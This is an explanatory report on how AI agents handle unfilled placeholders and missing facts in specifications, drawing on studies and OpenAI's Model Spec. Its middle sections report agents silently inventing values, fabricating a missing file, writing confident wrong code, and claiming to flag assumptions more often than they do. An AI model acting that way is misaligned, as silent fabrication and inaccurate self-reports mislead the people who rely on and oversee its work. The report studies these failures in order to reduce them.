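# How AI agents should act when instructions or specifications contain unfilled placeholders

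## What an unfilled placeholder is and what an agent can do about it

A placeholder is text that stands in for a real value or decision and that its writer expects somebody to replace. People leave placeholders in contracts, page layouts, source code and configuration files, usually so that the rest of the work can go ahead while one detail is still open. This causes problems when the document reaches its next reader with the placeholder still in it. Increasingly, that reader is an AI agent working from a ticket or specification that somebody else wrote. The agent can stop, ask a person, look up the value, or choose a value itself and carry on, but none of these options suits every placeholder.

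*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines an AI agent as one or more calls to a model wrapped in a process that acts on the outside world, takes in the results and decides whether to continue, ask for information, check its progress or stop. The harness is the software around the model, which gives it instructions, tools and sometimes a way to reach the user. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the harness lets the model search and edit files, run commands and ask the user questions, according to the company's *How Claude Code works*. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an agent means testing the harness and model together. An agent may therefore never ask questions because its harness gives it no way to reach the user.

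Take a ticket that instructs an agent to deploy an invoicing service. The service's configuration file contains these four lines:

```
retry_limit: TODO
company_name: {{COMPANY_NAME}}
payout_account: 000000000
footer: "Lorem ipsum dolor sit amet, consectetur adipiscing elit"
```

The company's name appears elsewhere in the repository, the project's store of files. A separate test file correctly uses the domain example.com. That makes five strings where a careful reader might pause.

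### Four kinds of placeholder

The line `company_name: {{COMPANY_NAME}}` contains a template variable, a named slot that a program or a person should have filled before anyone used the file. Such slots are common in software built on language models. Mao, He and Chen (2025), in *From Prompts to Templates*, sorted the slots in 2,163 prompt templates from open-source projects into four types. About half of the templates (50.9%) had a slot for the main material to process, such as `{{document}}`, and 43.4% had one for a short setting such as `{{language}}` or `{{username}}`. Slots for the user's question (24.5%) and for background such as the chat history (19.5%) were less common. A model did most of the sorting, with 81% accuracy on a sample of 80, so these percentages are approximate.

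Mao and colleagues' findings about slot names are more useful to an agent that meets an unfilled slot. The agent can be fairly sure what belongs in {{COMPANY_NAME}}. But "text" was the second most common slot name in the collection, and "input" was common too. An agent that finds a bare {{text}} in its instructions knows little more than that something is missing.

A TODO marker, as in `retry_limit: TODO`, marks work or a decision as outstanding, as do TBD and FIXME. (The retry limit is the number of times the service tries again after a failed request.) *What Makes a Good TODO Comment?* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) examined 2,863 TODO comments from popular Java projects and rated about 46.7% of them low quality, meaning ambiguous, short of information or useless to other developers. The average TODO stayed in the code for 166 days before somebody removed it, so a marker several months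 old is not unusual, and an agent cannot tell from its age whether anyone still plans to come back to it. These findings may not fully apply to the invoicing ticket, because a TODO comment usually sits beside code that already runs, while the marker in the configuration file takes the place of the value itself.

A dummy value has valid form but no real meaning. In the file, `payout_account: 000000000` is hard to catch because it passes a check that the field holds nine digits, while the word TODO would fail. For domain names, *Reserved Top Level DNS Names* (Eastlake and Panitz, 1999) addresses this problem by setting aside the ending .invalid for names that any reader should recognise as invalid at a glance. It also lists example.com among the domains reserved for use as examples. Nobody keeps a comparable register of fake account numbers, so an agent has to recognise a row of zeros as a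 dummy from its appearance and context.

Filler text is meaningless writing that stands in for real content. Lorem ipsum, the most common example, is a garbled passage of Cicero that designers use to judge a layout before anyone has written the real text. In the invoicing file, it shows that there should be a footer and roughly where it goes, but not what the footer should say, which could be a slogan or a legal notice.

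### Gaps with no mark

If the `retry_limit` line were deleted, the file would have an unmarked gap. The service would still need a retry limit, and the agent would know as much about the right number as before, but nothing in the file would show that a number is missing.

*HiddenLens* (2026), which describes a tool for finding hidden assumptions in software requirements, offers a definition that helps to place the difference. Let R be a requirement, W(R) everything that a competent software architect would have to assume in order to build it correctly, and E(R) the part of W(R) that the requirement states. The hidden assumptions are whatever remains:

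$$A(R) = W(R) \setminus E(R)$$

*HiddenLens* distinguishes hidden assumptions, which are absent from the text, from ambiguity, where readers can take the text in conflicting ways, and vagueness, where the text is too loose. Under this scheme, a visible placeholder is partly explicit and partly hidden. With `retry_limit: TODO` in the file, "there is a retry limit, and somebody must set it" belongs to E(R), while "the retry limit is 5" still belongs to A(R). If the line were deleted, both propositions would be hidden.

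An agent must notice an unmarked gap before it can decide what to do about it, while a TODO makes the gap explicit. Most experiments on incomplete tasks remove information without marking the gap, so a poor result may come from failure to notice it. The same agent might do much better if a TODO marked the gap, or it might not, because an agent can recognize a marker and still replace it with an invented number.

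An agent can also hide a placeholder without resolving it. If it deletes the TODO without setting a limit, or replaces it with a made-up number without reporting it, the next reader can't tell that anything is missing. Human developers do something similar. *Wait For It* (Maipradit, Treude and colleagues, 2019) studied 335 commits (recorded changes to code) from five open-source projects. An earlier dataset had listed all of them as removing comments in which developers admitted to shortcuts or unfinished work. Of the commits that did remove such a comment, 58% had not fixed the problem it described. Often the comment was removed along with the surrounding code, which is reasonable, but a missing TODO is still weak evidence that anybody did the work.

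### One string, several meanings

An agent can recognise a placeholder without knowing why the value is missing. `retry_limit: TODO` might be a value that someone forgot, or a decision that the team put off on purpose, say until it has measured how often requests fail. Maipradit and colleagues call this deliberate kind of delay "on-hold" debt when a comment shows that the developer is waiting for an event or for work elsewhere. One comment in the Apache Camel project marks a block of copied code for removal once the maintainers of another project, Spring, have fixed a particular bug, and an agent that removed the block before then would break something.

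Such comments made up 5% of the sample. Requests for missing functionality (44%) and restructuring (17%) were more common. Another 15% asked for clarification, such as a developer's comment wondering why the code used nanoseconds and not milliseconds, so a TODO may call for an answer rather than a change to the code. The sample contains only comments that somebody eventually touched, so it may well underrepresent those left for years.

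Some TODOs are out of date. *Automated Identification of On-hold Self-admitted Technical Debt* (2020) reproduces a report to the developers of Hadoop, a data-processing system, listing comments that were waiting on issues already closed. According to the report, in some such cases the work is complete and the leftover comment only confuses people. *Automating the Removal of Obsolete TODO Comments* (2021) covers out-of-date TODOs more broadly, including those that never named a condition. An agent that stops at one of these TODOs is waiting for a decision that someone has already made.

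Other strings look like placeholders but are correct as they stand. The templates that Mao and colleagues collected all contain slots that belong there. If an agent replaced {{username}} with a real user's name in the source file, every later user would be given that name. The same braces are a fault in the invoicing ticket because the file is now a live configuration and no longer a template.

The domain example.com appears in at least three contexts. In documentation it is an illustration that the reader should replace. In a test file it is often the right permanent choice. OpenStack's *Developer Guidelines*, written for contributors to an open-source cloud platform, list the reserved domains and warn that spammers will probably harvest a real email address from the codebase. In a live system it is probably a mistake. Eastlake and Panitz warned in 1999 that examples meant only for documentation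 can end up in released code, and IANA, which maintains these names, says in its *Example Domains* notice that it still expects some stray traffic from wrongly configured applications. To tell these cases apart, an agent has to read the surrounding file and consider what will happen when somebody runs it.

### Halt, ask, infer, proceed

Halting means stopping the affected work. An agent can halt the deployment over the payout account and still run the tests. Asking means putting a question to a person. Inferring means finding the value in available evidence, such as by searching the repository and returning the company's name and the file that contains it. Proceeding means continuing with a chosen value or with the blank still in the text.

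An agent that sets the retry limit to 3 because another of the company's services uses 3 is inferring the value from evidence that a colleague could check, though the evidence may be thin. If it picks 3 because many programs use 3, it is guessing, even if sensibly, because it knows something about programs in general but nothing about what this team wants.

An agent can declare a guess or make it silently. A declared assumption is a value that the agent chose and reported so that a person can correct it. For example, the agent sets the retry limit to 3 and adds that nobody had specified it. A silent guess is the same 3 without the report. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) gives a usable test for whether generated code contains an assumption: the request does not state it, the code behaves as if it were true, and at least one alternative would also satisfy the request but produce noticeably different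 behaviour. A retry limit of 3 meets all three conditions, since a limit of 5 would also satisfy the ticket but act differently on the fourth failure. The tool in *AssumptionMiner* has the model list its assumptions alongside the code, each with a description, the lines it governs and the alternatives, though a single sentence would usually be enough.

The agent can also proceed without inventing a value. It can treat the dummy value as real and deploy the service with 000000000 as the account. The result still resembles a silent guess, because the deployment looks complete. Or the agent can leave the blank in place and report it, for example by handing over a configuration that is complete except for `retry_limit`, which is still set to TODO, with a note pointing to that line.

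*AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) classifies agents' responses a little differently. In the study, 18 models each carried out 86 everyday tasks three times, and the researchers labelled how each agent treated the first missing fact that could change the result. The labels separate agents that ask and wait from those that ask and keep working, and flagged assumptions from unflagged ones. But "flagged" covers both placeholders left in the answer and values the agent chose and declared, and looking the fact up has no label of its own. Most of the gaps were unmarked, because the user had not thought to mention the detail. Models from Qwen and Google often filled these gaps without asking or saying so. Song and colleagues illustrate the harm with a traveller who relies on public transport and books a room from an itinerary, then discovers that the plan assumed a car.

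An agent's own account of its habits isn't much of a guide either. When Song and colleagues asked 14 of the models how they typically handle missing information, 62.1% of the answers were "proceeds with flagged assumptions", but in the recorded work those models did so 35.5% of the time on average.

Coding agents' responses vary even more. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) reports trials of six pairings of model and harness on programming tasks, with every fact the tasks depended on withheld, again without placeholders to mark the gaps. The agent reported that it was blocked in 17 of 46 trials. Claude Opus did so in all eight of its trials and Claude Haiku in one of eight. Both ran in Claude Code, so the harness cannot explain that difference. GPT-5 in Codex CLI and GLM-5.2 in opencode never reported a block in their 14 combined trials and wrote confident,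 wrong code each time. Because both the model and the harness differed in those pairings, the trials cannot separate their effects. Haiku fabricated the missing file in three of its eight trials. Elsewhere in the experiments, agents wrote their own placeholders into the code, which at least gave the next reader a way to spot the gap.

### Why one rule will not do

A single rule for every placeholder would work badly for the invoicing service. "Always halt" would stop the deployment over a company name that one search would find, and over a test file with nothing wrong in it. "Always ask" would send someone five questions, including one the agent could answer from the repository and one about example.com that has no useful answer. A person who gets enough questions like these will stop reading them, and could then miss the one about the payout account in the same message.

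"Always infer" works well for the company name, but if the team has never chosen a retry limit, searching won't find one. For the payout account, the rule could be harmful, because an agent determined to find an account number may well find one in an old invoice or a sample file, which is poor evidence of where the company wants its money to go now. "Always proceed and declare it" might be tolerable for the retry limit, but for the account it means the agent chooses where the money goes and only reports the choice afterwards.

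A rule based on how a value looks doesn't work either. An agent that replaces every dummy value will damage the test file, and one that leaves them all alone will send the row of zeros into a live payment system. Software that rejects blanks can catch some of these strings, but it will miss 000000000 because that isn't blank.

The stage of the work also matters. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before the model edits it, so a user can undo a bad retry limit with a couple of keystrokes. Anthropic notes that the snapshots do not cover actions on remote systems, such as databases and deployments. The ticket asks for a deployment, so a wrong guess that is easy to undo in the file may do more harm once it is deployed. The agent therefore has to weigh the harm a wrong value could do against the trouble a question would cause.

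## When asking is worth the interruption

A short calculation captures this trade-off. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent's best guess is right, $L$ the loss if it is wrong, and $C$ the cost of asking, including the other person's time and any delay. On average, a guess costs $(1-p)L$. If the person knows the right value, a question costs $C$. The agent should therefore ask when

$$(1-p)L > C$$

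or, put another way, when $p$ is below $1 - C/L$. If a mistake costs 20 times as much as a question, the agent should be at least 95% sure before it guesses. If a mistake costs less than a question, it should guess even when it has no idea.

The left-hand side is a simple case of what decision theorists call the value of information, which is how much better a decision turns out, on average, if the decision-maker learns something first. Here a correct answer removes the whole expected loss, so it is worth $(1-p)L$.

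### Searching first, and steps that can be undone

Searching adds a loss of $s$ but may raise the agent's chance of being right to a higher value $p'$. If the search finds something, guessing from the result has an expected loss of $s + (1-p')L$. If it finds nothing, the agent has lost $s$ and still has to choose between guessing and asking. For an agent, $s$ is usually small because reading files takes up nobody's time.

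How often a search could help depends on the setting. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classified 19,022 steps from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, by the type of information missing. In 89.1% of cases it concerned the outside world, such as the state of a booking or a company policy, and in 10.9% what the user wanted. The share concerning the outside world may well be lower in a software repository, because these gaps were mostly unmarked and customer-service agents work with databases built to answer such questions.

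Li and colleagues also built a system that chooses between asking, looking things up and acting. It generates several interpretations of the user's goal, works out the next action under each, and asks the user if those actions differ. If the goal is clear but the right action is still uncertain, it checks the tools and records. It clarifies the goal first because the goal can affect what it needs to look up. By the same test, the agent should look up the company name but ask about the footer text, which depends on what the team wants.

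A reversible step changes $L$. If somebody catches the mistake in time, the loss is only the rework, $r$. With a probability $d$ of catching it, the expected loss from a wrong value becomes

$$L_{\text{rev}} = d\,r + (1-d)L$$

This can make acting and accepting correction better than asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea with an assistant called REVOIR. It simulates what it would gain from asking a question and from acting and being corrected, subtracts a penalty for each, and takes the better option. One set of question-answering tests compared a version where the assistant's first answer was final with one where a simulated user could correct it. REVOIR asked fewer questions when corrections were possible, and needed fewer questions and corrections in total than the other methods. But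 the simulated user's job was to correct any answer that missed the point, which puts $d$ close to 1, and a busy colleague may be less reliable.

### The invoicing service in numbers

The figures here, all in minutes of staff time, are invented to show how the calculation works, and a real team would choose its own. Each interruption takes away 8 minutes of concentration, and each question takes 2 minutes to read and answer, so interrupting someone with a single question uses 10 minutes.

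| Blank | Best guess | $p$ | $L$ | Silent guess costs | Best choice on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `retry_limit` | 3 | 0.7 | 40 | 12 | Set it to 3 and say so (1.7) |
| `company_name` | Name of the project folder | 0.7 | 100 | 30 | Search the repository (1.5) |
| `payout_account` | Number from an old invoice | 0.9 | 10,000 | 1,000 | Ask (10) |
| `footer` | No footer | 0.4 | 15 | 9 | Leave it out (9) |

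Silently guessing the retry limit takes up slightly more time on average than asking. But the limit only matters once requests start to fail, so a colleague has time to read a note about the guess. Suppose the note takes half a minute to read, and colleagues catch 95% of wrong limits in time and fix them in 2 minutes each. If each of the other 5% takes up 40 minutes, a wrong limit takes up 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 40 = 3.9 minutes on average. With a 30% chance that the guess is wrong, guessing and leaving a note takes an average of 0.3 × 3.9 + 0.5, or about 1.7 minutes.

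For the company name, half a minute of searching raises $p$ to 0.99. The expected time lost is then 0.5 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.5 minutes, compared with 30 minutes for guessing from the folder.

The agent should ask for the payout account number, though, because the company may never recover money sent to the wrong account. Guessing would be better than asking only if the agent were more than 99.9% sure of the number, and an old invoice can't justify that much confidence.

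Whether to ask about the footer is a close call. The first invoices go out as soon as the service is live, so a note would come too late, but resending them is only a small nuisance. If the footer were a legal notice, $L$ would be much larger and the agent should ask.

### One message, and no answer until morning

Most of the time a question takes comes from the interruption, which several questions can share. Asking about all four blanks separately would take 40 minutes, while one message with four questions would take 8 + 4 × 2 = 16. The payout account already justifies the 8-minute interruption, so any other question is worth including if it saves more than the 2 minutes it adds. The footer question saves 9, so it should go in. The retry limit and company name stay out, because the agent can deal with each for less than 2 minutes. Grouping can also justify a message when no single question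 would. Two footers, each with an expected loss of 9 minutes, would justify a joint message that takes 12.

The agent has to find the blanks early to group them, and early answers also help more. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed information from tasks without marking the gap, then supplied it at fixed points during the work. On one benchmark, when the missing information concerned the goal, agents solved 78% of tasks in at least one of three attempts if they received it a tenth of the way through. The figure was 50% at three tenths and 39% at seven tenths, about the same as the 40% without it. The benefit of supplying missing inputs, such as which data source to use, declined more slowly. According to the paper's abstract, any clarification after the halfway point is worse than none, but in the paper's own results on a set of code-repair tasks,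 a missing constraint still helped when it arrived nine tenths of the way through.

Gulati and colleagues attribute the decline in an answer's value to actions that depend on the missing fact and that the agent can't take back. If these make up a fraction $c$ of its actions so far, the answer can be worth at most $1-c$ of its original value. An agent can search a specification for visible placeholders, such as TODO markers and empty template variables, before it starts, when an answer is worth most. But it may discover an unmarked gap only after building on a wrong assumption.

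Sometimes nobody is there to answer. A customer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and had three proposed code changes ready in the morning. If an agent running overnight stops everything at the first question, $C$ includes the whole night's work. It does better to set aside the part that depends on the answer and continue with the rest. For the invoicing service, it can find the company name, set the retry limit, run the tests and prepare the deployment without launching it. It leaves the account number placeholder unfilled and puts the question at the top of its handover note.

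If a late launch loses the company the equivalent of 300 minutes, asking about the account now loses it 310. That is well below the 1,000 minutes a guess would lose, so the launch should wait. The agent can then also wait for an answer about the footer without delaying the launch further.

### Where the calculation comes from

Eric Horvitz set out much of this reasoning in 1999, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. His example was LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's Outlook email program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, and then did nothing, asked, or went ahead and filled in an appointment. With $G$ for the user having that goal, $E$ for the evidence in the message and $u$ for the value of each outcome, the expected value of taking action $A$ is

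$$eu(A\mid E) = p(G\mid E)\,u(A,G) + [1-p(G\mid E)]\,u(A,\neg G)$$

Similar equations give the value of asking and of doing nothing. Each value is a straight line when plotted against the probability of $G$, and the best option at a given probability is the one whose line is highest. This typically produces two thresholds. The system does nothing below the lower one, asks between them, and acts above the upper one.

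The rule for placeholders is a special case of the upper threshold. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent's guess is right. If a right guess causes no loss, a wrong one causes a loss of $L$, and a question causes a loss of $C$ either way, then asking and acting have the same expected loss at $p = 1 - C/L$. The lower threshold covers the example.com in the test file, which the agent should leave alone without asking.

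Horvitz also recommended "doing less", but doing it correctly, when the system is unsure. If LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and let the user finish scheduling. An agent does much the same when it fills in all but one value in a configuration file and clearly marks the blank.

Horvitz's thresholds help a system decide whether to ask. Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, looked at which question to choose, using posts from technical help forums. They scored each candidate question $q_i$ about a post $x$ by the expected value of perfect information, averaging over its possible answers $a_j$:

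$$\text{EVPI}(q_i\mid x) = \sum_j P(a_j\mid x, q_i)\,U(x + a_j)$$

$P$ is the probability of getting an answer, and $U$ measures how complete the post would be with that answer added. The system found ten similar posts, took the questions people had asked there as candidates and the posters' replies as possible answers, and used neural networks to estimate $P$ and $U$. In one example, someone needs help with the Ubuntu operating system. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a better question than whether they run one exact version, because the helper learns very little from a "no".

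For 27.7% of 500 posts, the system's first choice was a question that at least one of two experts had called the best. A neural network with the same inputs but without the EVPI calculation reached 25.2%, and random choice 17.5%. When Rao and Daumé removed the question originally asked about each post, the differences between the neural models were no longer statistically significant. The formula also leaves out the burden of asking, so it can rank questions but can't show whether any of them is worth sending. Ranking is therefore less useful for a marked blank like {{COMPANY_NAME}}, where the question is obvious, than for a bare {{text}} or an unmarked gap.

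Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, applied the idea to the arguments an agent must fill in when it calls a software tool. This is close to filling in a configuration file. Their agent works in a loop:

1. It drafts several possible tool calls, marking any argument it doesn't know.
2. It gives each argument a certainty: 1 if the value is known, 1 divided by the number of options if the list of options is finite, and a tiny number (0.0001) if the possibilities are endless. The certainty of a call, $\pi_c$, is the product of these.
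3. It writes candidate questions and scores them. A question sorts the possible calls into groups $C_1, \dots, C_M$ according to the answer, and its value is

$$\text{EVPI}(q) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \max_{c\in C_m}\pi_c - \max_c \pi_c$$

4. It subtracts a penalty for each time it has already asked about the same argument, then asks the question with the highest score. It uses the answer to narrow the options and starts again.
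5. It makes the call once it is certain enough, once no question scores well enough to be worth asking, or once it reaches a limit on questions.

If an agent is choosing among three possible calls, each with a certainty of 1/3, a question that tells all three apart is worth 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. A question that only separates the first call from the other two is worth 1/3 + 1/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. The method allows some grouping, since a single question can cover several arguments.

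With GPT-4o on ambiguous requests, the method got 59.7% of tool calls fully right and asked 1.39 questions per task, while the best competing method got 55.7% right and asked 2.56. But it also asked 1.08 unnecessary questions per task when the request already contained everything it needed. It also counts every wrong call the same, regardless of harm. An unknown account number and an unknown footer would both get the same very low certainty, and the agent would have no way to tell that only a wrong account number could lose the company money.

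The agent in *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) takes the stakes into account. It asks only if the expected improvement in the outcome exceeds a fixed penalty per question. A correct medical diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct guess in an animal game, so the same penalty could justify more questions about a patient. The method matched or beat carefully tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. It did less well when the penalty was high. In one test at the highest penalty, it scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0.

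### Where the calculation can fail

An agent with a poor estimate of $p$ will ask at the wrong times. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had models estimate the probability that finished code changes, written by an agent built on the same model, were correct. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73%, but only 35% of the changes were correct. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 77% against an actual 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 61% against 27%. With $L$ at 20 minutes and $C$ at 10, an agent that estimates a 73% chance of being right expects to lose 5.4 minutes by guessing, so it guesses. If the true chance is 35%, the expected loss is 13 minutes and it should have asked. Agents may do better with placeholders, because judging one blank is easier than judging a whole code change.

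Telling the models to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced their overconfidence, and for GPT a statistical correction based on past results removed nearly all of the average error. But GPT's estimates were only slightly better than chance at separating good changes from bad ones, and a correction that lowers every estimate won't show the agent which guess is wrong. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports some success from rewarding a model for confidence that matches its results. In text-based games, the model learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at a given task would fail. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has the agent report its confidence in an action separately from its uncertainty about the request. That distinction suits the retry limit, since an agent can know exactly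 how to set the limit without knowing what number the team wants.

A large potential loss also offers some protection against overconfidence. Even an agent that is wrongly 99% sure of the payout account would expect to lose 100 minutes by guessing, ten times what it would lose by asking. A bad estimate of $p$ does the most damage when the loss from a wrong guess is moderate.

That makes $L$ important, and the user usually knows it better than the agent does. A wrong retry limit may look harmless to an agent that doesn't know a supplier charges for every request. The researchers avoided this problem in their experiments by deciding in advance how bad each mistake would be. In LookOut, users could set the values of the outcomes, or the two thresholds, themselves. A team can do something similar by writing in its project instructions that agents may choose retry limits but must never choose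 bank details. Without such guidance, an agent should assume that mistakes with payments, deletions and messages to outsiders are serious. AI developers also single out actions that are hard to reverse in their own rules.

The person answering can be wrong too, especially after too many questions. If $r_a$ is the probability that the answer is right, asking is worthwhile only when

$$(r_a - p)L > C$$

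If someone approves whatever the agent suggests, $r_a$ equals $p$ and the question achieves nothing.

There is good evidence that people get careless with permission prompts, which ask them to approve an agent's next action. Claude Code users approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But in a small study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read such prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make them go away. In Anthropic's tests, as reported by the website Hyrax, people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

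Asking fewer, better questions should help. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that ask people to approve a whole plan instead of each step. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, which suggests they read plans more closely than individual steps, although plans may also give them more to disagree with. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) proposes that permission prompts show whether an action can be undone and warn more strongly when it can't. It also helps to ask questions that the user can't answer with a "yes", such as "Which account should receive the payouts?" If the agent instead asks "I found this account number in an old invoice. Shall I use it?", the user can agree without checking anything.

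Declared assumptions also depend on attentive readers. Guessing the retry limit lost little time because colleagues caught 95% of the wrong values. If they skim the agent's notes and catch only 5%, the declared guess loses about 12 minutes instead of 1.7, and the agent should also ask about the retry limit in its message about the payout account.

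## What AI developers tell their models to do

AI companies publish some of the instructions they give their models about missing information. These appear in general documents on how a model should behave in any product, and in system prompts, the standing instructions that a product's maker places ahead of every task. Both show what a company wants its model to do, which may differ from what the model does.

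The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) admits that the models in its products "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, OpenAI says the same about the October 2026 version. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) call the Spec a "north star" and present tests that OpenAI uses to measure how well its models follow it.

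OpenAI wrote most of the relevant rules for unclear or missing information in general, so applying them to a marked blank takes some interpretation.

### Safe guesses and costly mistakes

The Model Spec gives every rule a level of authority. The highest level is root, which nobody can override, followed by system, developer, user and guideline. Users and developers can override a user-level rule if they do so explicitly, while context alone can override a guideline. These levels matter when a ticket tells the agent to finish the job without asking questions.

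OpenAI gives models a root-level instruction for when they can't work out what the user wants: the model should give "a robust answer or a safe guess if it can", stating its assumptions and asking questions as appropriate. Agents should be cautious and minimise the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. In the invoicing service, an agent could fairly safely guess a retry limit of 3, but it couldn't safely fill in an account number from an old invoice.

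OpenAI has a separate rule for instructions that probably contain a mistake, such as a missing "not" or two contradictory details. The model should lean towards asking before it does anything potentially costly. An unfilled {{COMPANY_NAME}} looks like the same kind of mistake, although OpenAI doesn't list it as an example. Since the rule concerns costly actions, the agent could still take the name from the repository and mention that the placeholder was unfilled. But it should ask about the row of zeros in a live payment setting.

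The rules on side effects, also at root level in 2025, favour steps that are easy to undo. Before an irreversible step, the model should consider a backup or a dry run. If it still doesn't know what the user would prefer, it can make reasonable assumptions, provided they would be acceptable in every plausible scenario. Many retry limits would pass that test, but no guessed account number would, because a plausible guess could still be the wrong account.

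In another part of the same rule, OpenAI tells its models to treat side effects as real unless somebody explicitly says otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. An agent that finds dummy values such as 000000000 and lorem ipsum in one file therefore can't assume that it is in a test environment where launching the service will do no harm.

### Agreeing the limits in advance

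OpenAI expects long tasks to involve "filling in missing details" and accepts that a user can't confirm every step. It therefore requires the user and the model to share an understanding of which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when the model must pause. The model must stay within these limits even if exceeding them seems to be in the user's interest.

In OpenAI's example, a user asks a model to book a business trip to London, giving the dates, the departure airport and the part of town, but no budget. The recommended reply proposes a limit of $4,000, assumes non-stop flights and promises to finish booking within 24 hours. It then asks whether to go ahead. The model fills in the blanks itself, but the user sees the values before it spends anything. An agent could do the same with the invoicing ticket by listing the values it plans to use and waiting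 for approval before the launch.

OpenAI also warns against limits so narrow that people have to confirm trivial actions, because they may start to approve everything automatically.

### When OpenAI prefers a question

The Spec's most direct advice on missing information is only a guideline. The model should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, as in the expected-cost rule. It should search files or other trusted sources first and ask only if it is still uncertain. OpenAI suggests stating an assumption the user can correct instead of asking a trivial question, and starting preliminary work while waiting for an answer.

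OpenAI's examples show how hard it is to decide when a model should guess and when it should ask. Asked about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should assume Rochester, New York, and offer to look at another Rochester. But if someone asks for the roster of "the Giants", OpenAI treats a guess without any context as a violation. The model should ask which of three teams the user means, unless it remembers that the user supports San Francisco. A wrong guess would do little harm in either case. The difference may be that one Rochester is much more likely to be meant than any one team, but OpenAI doesn't say how likely a meaning must be before the model should assume it.

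A further guideline restricts clarifying questions to interactive settings. If another program will read the output, the model should proceed despite some ambiguity. In one example, a developer wants Python code translated into JavaScript and asks for nothing but valid code. In the recommended answer, the model assumes the code will run in Node.js, a common environment for JavaScript, rather than asking. It states this assumption in a code comment because the output can't include any text outside the code.

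An agent that runs as a nightly job might fall under this guideline, since nobody is there to answer its questions. But the rule about irreversible costs had higher authority in the 2025 Spec, so the agent was still not allowed to make up an account number.

TODO markers usually sit in files, and OpenAI gives text in files no authority by default. It makes an exception when a user asks a coding assistant to build something, because the user implicitly wants the assistant to respect README files and relevant comments. The agent can therefore follow a comment beside the retry limit that reads "TODO: use the same value as the billing service", since the instruction is low-risk and clearly intended. It should ask before following a comment beside the account that reads "TODO: copy from last invoice", because doing so could have serious side effects. In less clear cases, OpenAI tells the model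 to proceed on its best guess and "loudly call out the assumption".

OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes when a model answers a question, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. If the same ranking applied to placeholders, reporting a blank would be better than filling it with a wrong assumption that the agent discloses, and a wrong guess that it doesn't disclose would be worst. But the ranking doesn't show how much worse each outcome is, so an agent can't use it to decide how sure it must be before filling in a value.

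### Placeholders in the model's own work

OpenAI also says its models should generally prefer "an immediately usable artifact", such as a complete email, to something that needs more work from the user. If a code file is too long for one message, the model should send it in parts. OpenAI counts it as a violation to shorten some portions and leave the user to fill them in.

The closest example to a visible placeholder comes from OpenAI. A user asks for help writing a Valentine's card to their husband, and the model writes one that begins "My Dearest [Husband's Name]". OpenAI labels this a violation and prefers a reply that asks about the tone and any special memories. However, OpenAI objects to the card because it is generic, which changing the greeting to "My Dearest Husband" would not fix, so the bracketed name may not be the main problem.

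These passages discourage unfinished work but don't ban placeholders. Taken alone, they could encourage an agent to invent a value, because `retry_limit: 3` looks more finished than `retry_limit: TODO`. The rule against lying discourages this, since by default the model must not deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding. An agent that put a made-up account number in a finished-looking file would be withholding the fact that it was made up. OpenAI also tells the model to leave out uncertain details that aren't essential, so an agent could omit the footer if it is only a slogan.

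If a user asks the model to translate or reformat a text, OpenAI wants it to change nothing else, so an agent translating an email template should leave {{username}} unchanged.

### The October 2026 rewrite

OpenAI has revised the Spec at least twice since then. In August 2026, it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). A ticket that treats a row of zeros as a working bank account contains such a premise.

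A larger rewrite followed on 29 October. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. OpenAI reorganised the Spec around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new Model Spec with the old one and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The new version keeps the advice on unclear intent, in a longer form. If a request is ambiguous, the model should cover several readings where possible, seek clarification as needed, or offer a safer alternative.

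The rule on controlling side effects has moved from root level to user level, so a user or developer can now override it explicitly. The instruction to treat side effects as real remains at root level. Mowshowitz regrets the move but reports the AI model Opus's assessment that it makes no functional difference, given what users could already do. For the invoicing service, "finish without asking questions" would still be a weak reason to guess the account number, since it doesn't mention payments or permit the agent to take risks with them. "Use the number from the last invoice, I accept the risk" would be much clearer permission.

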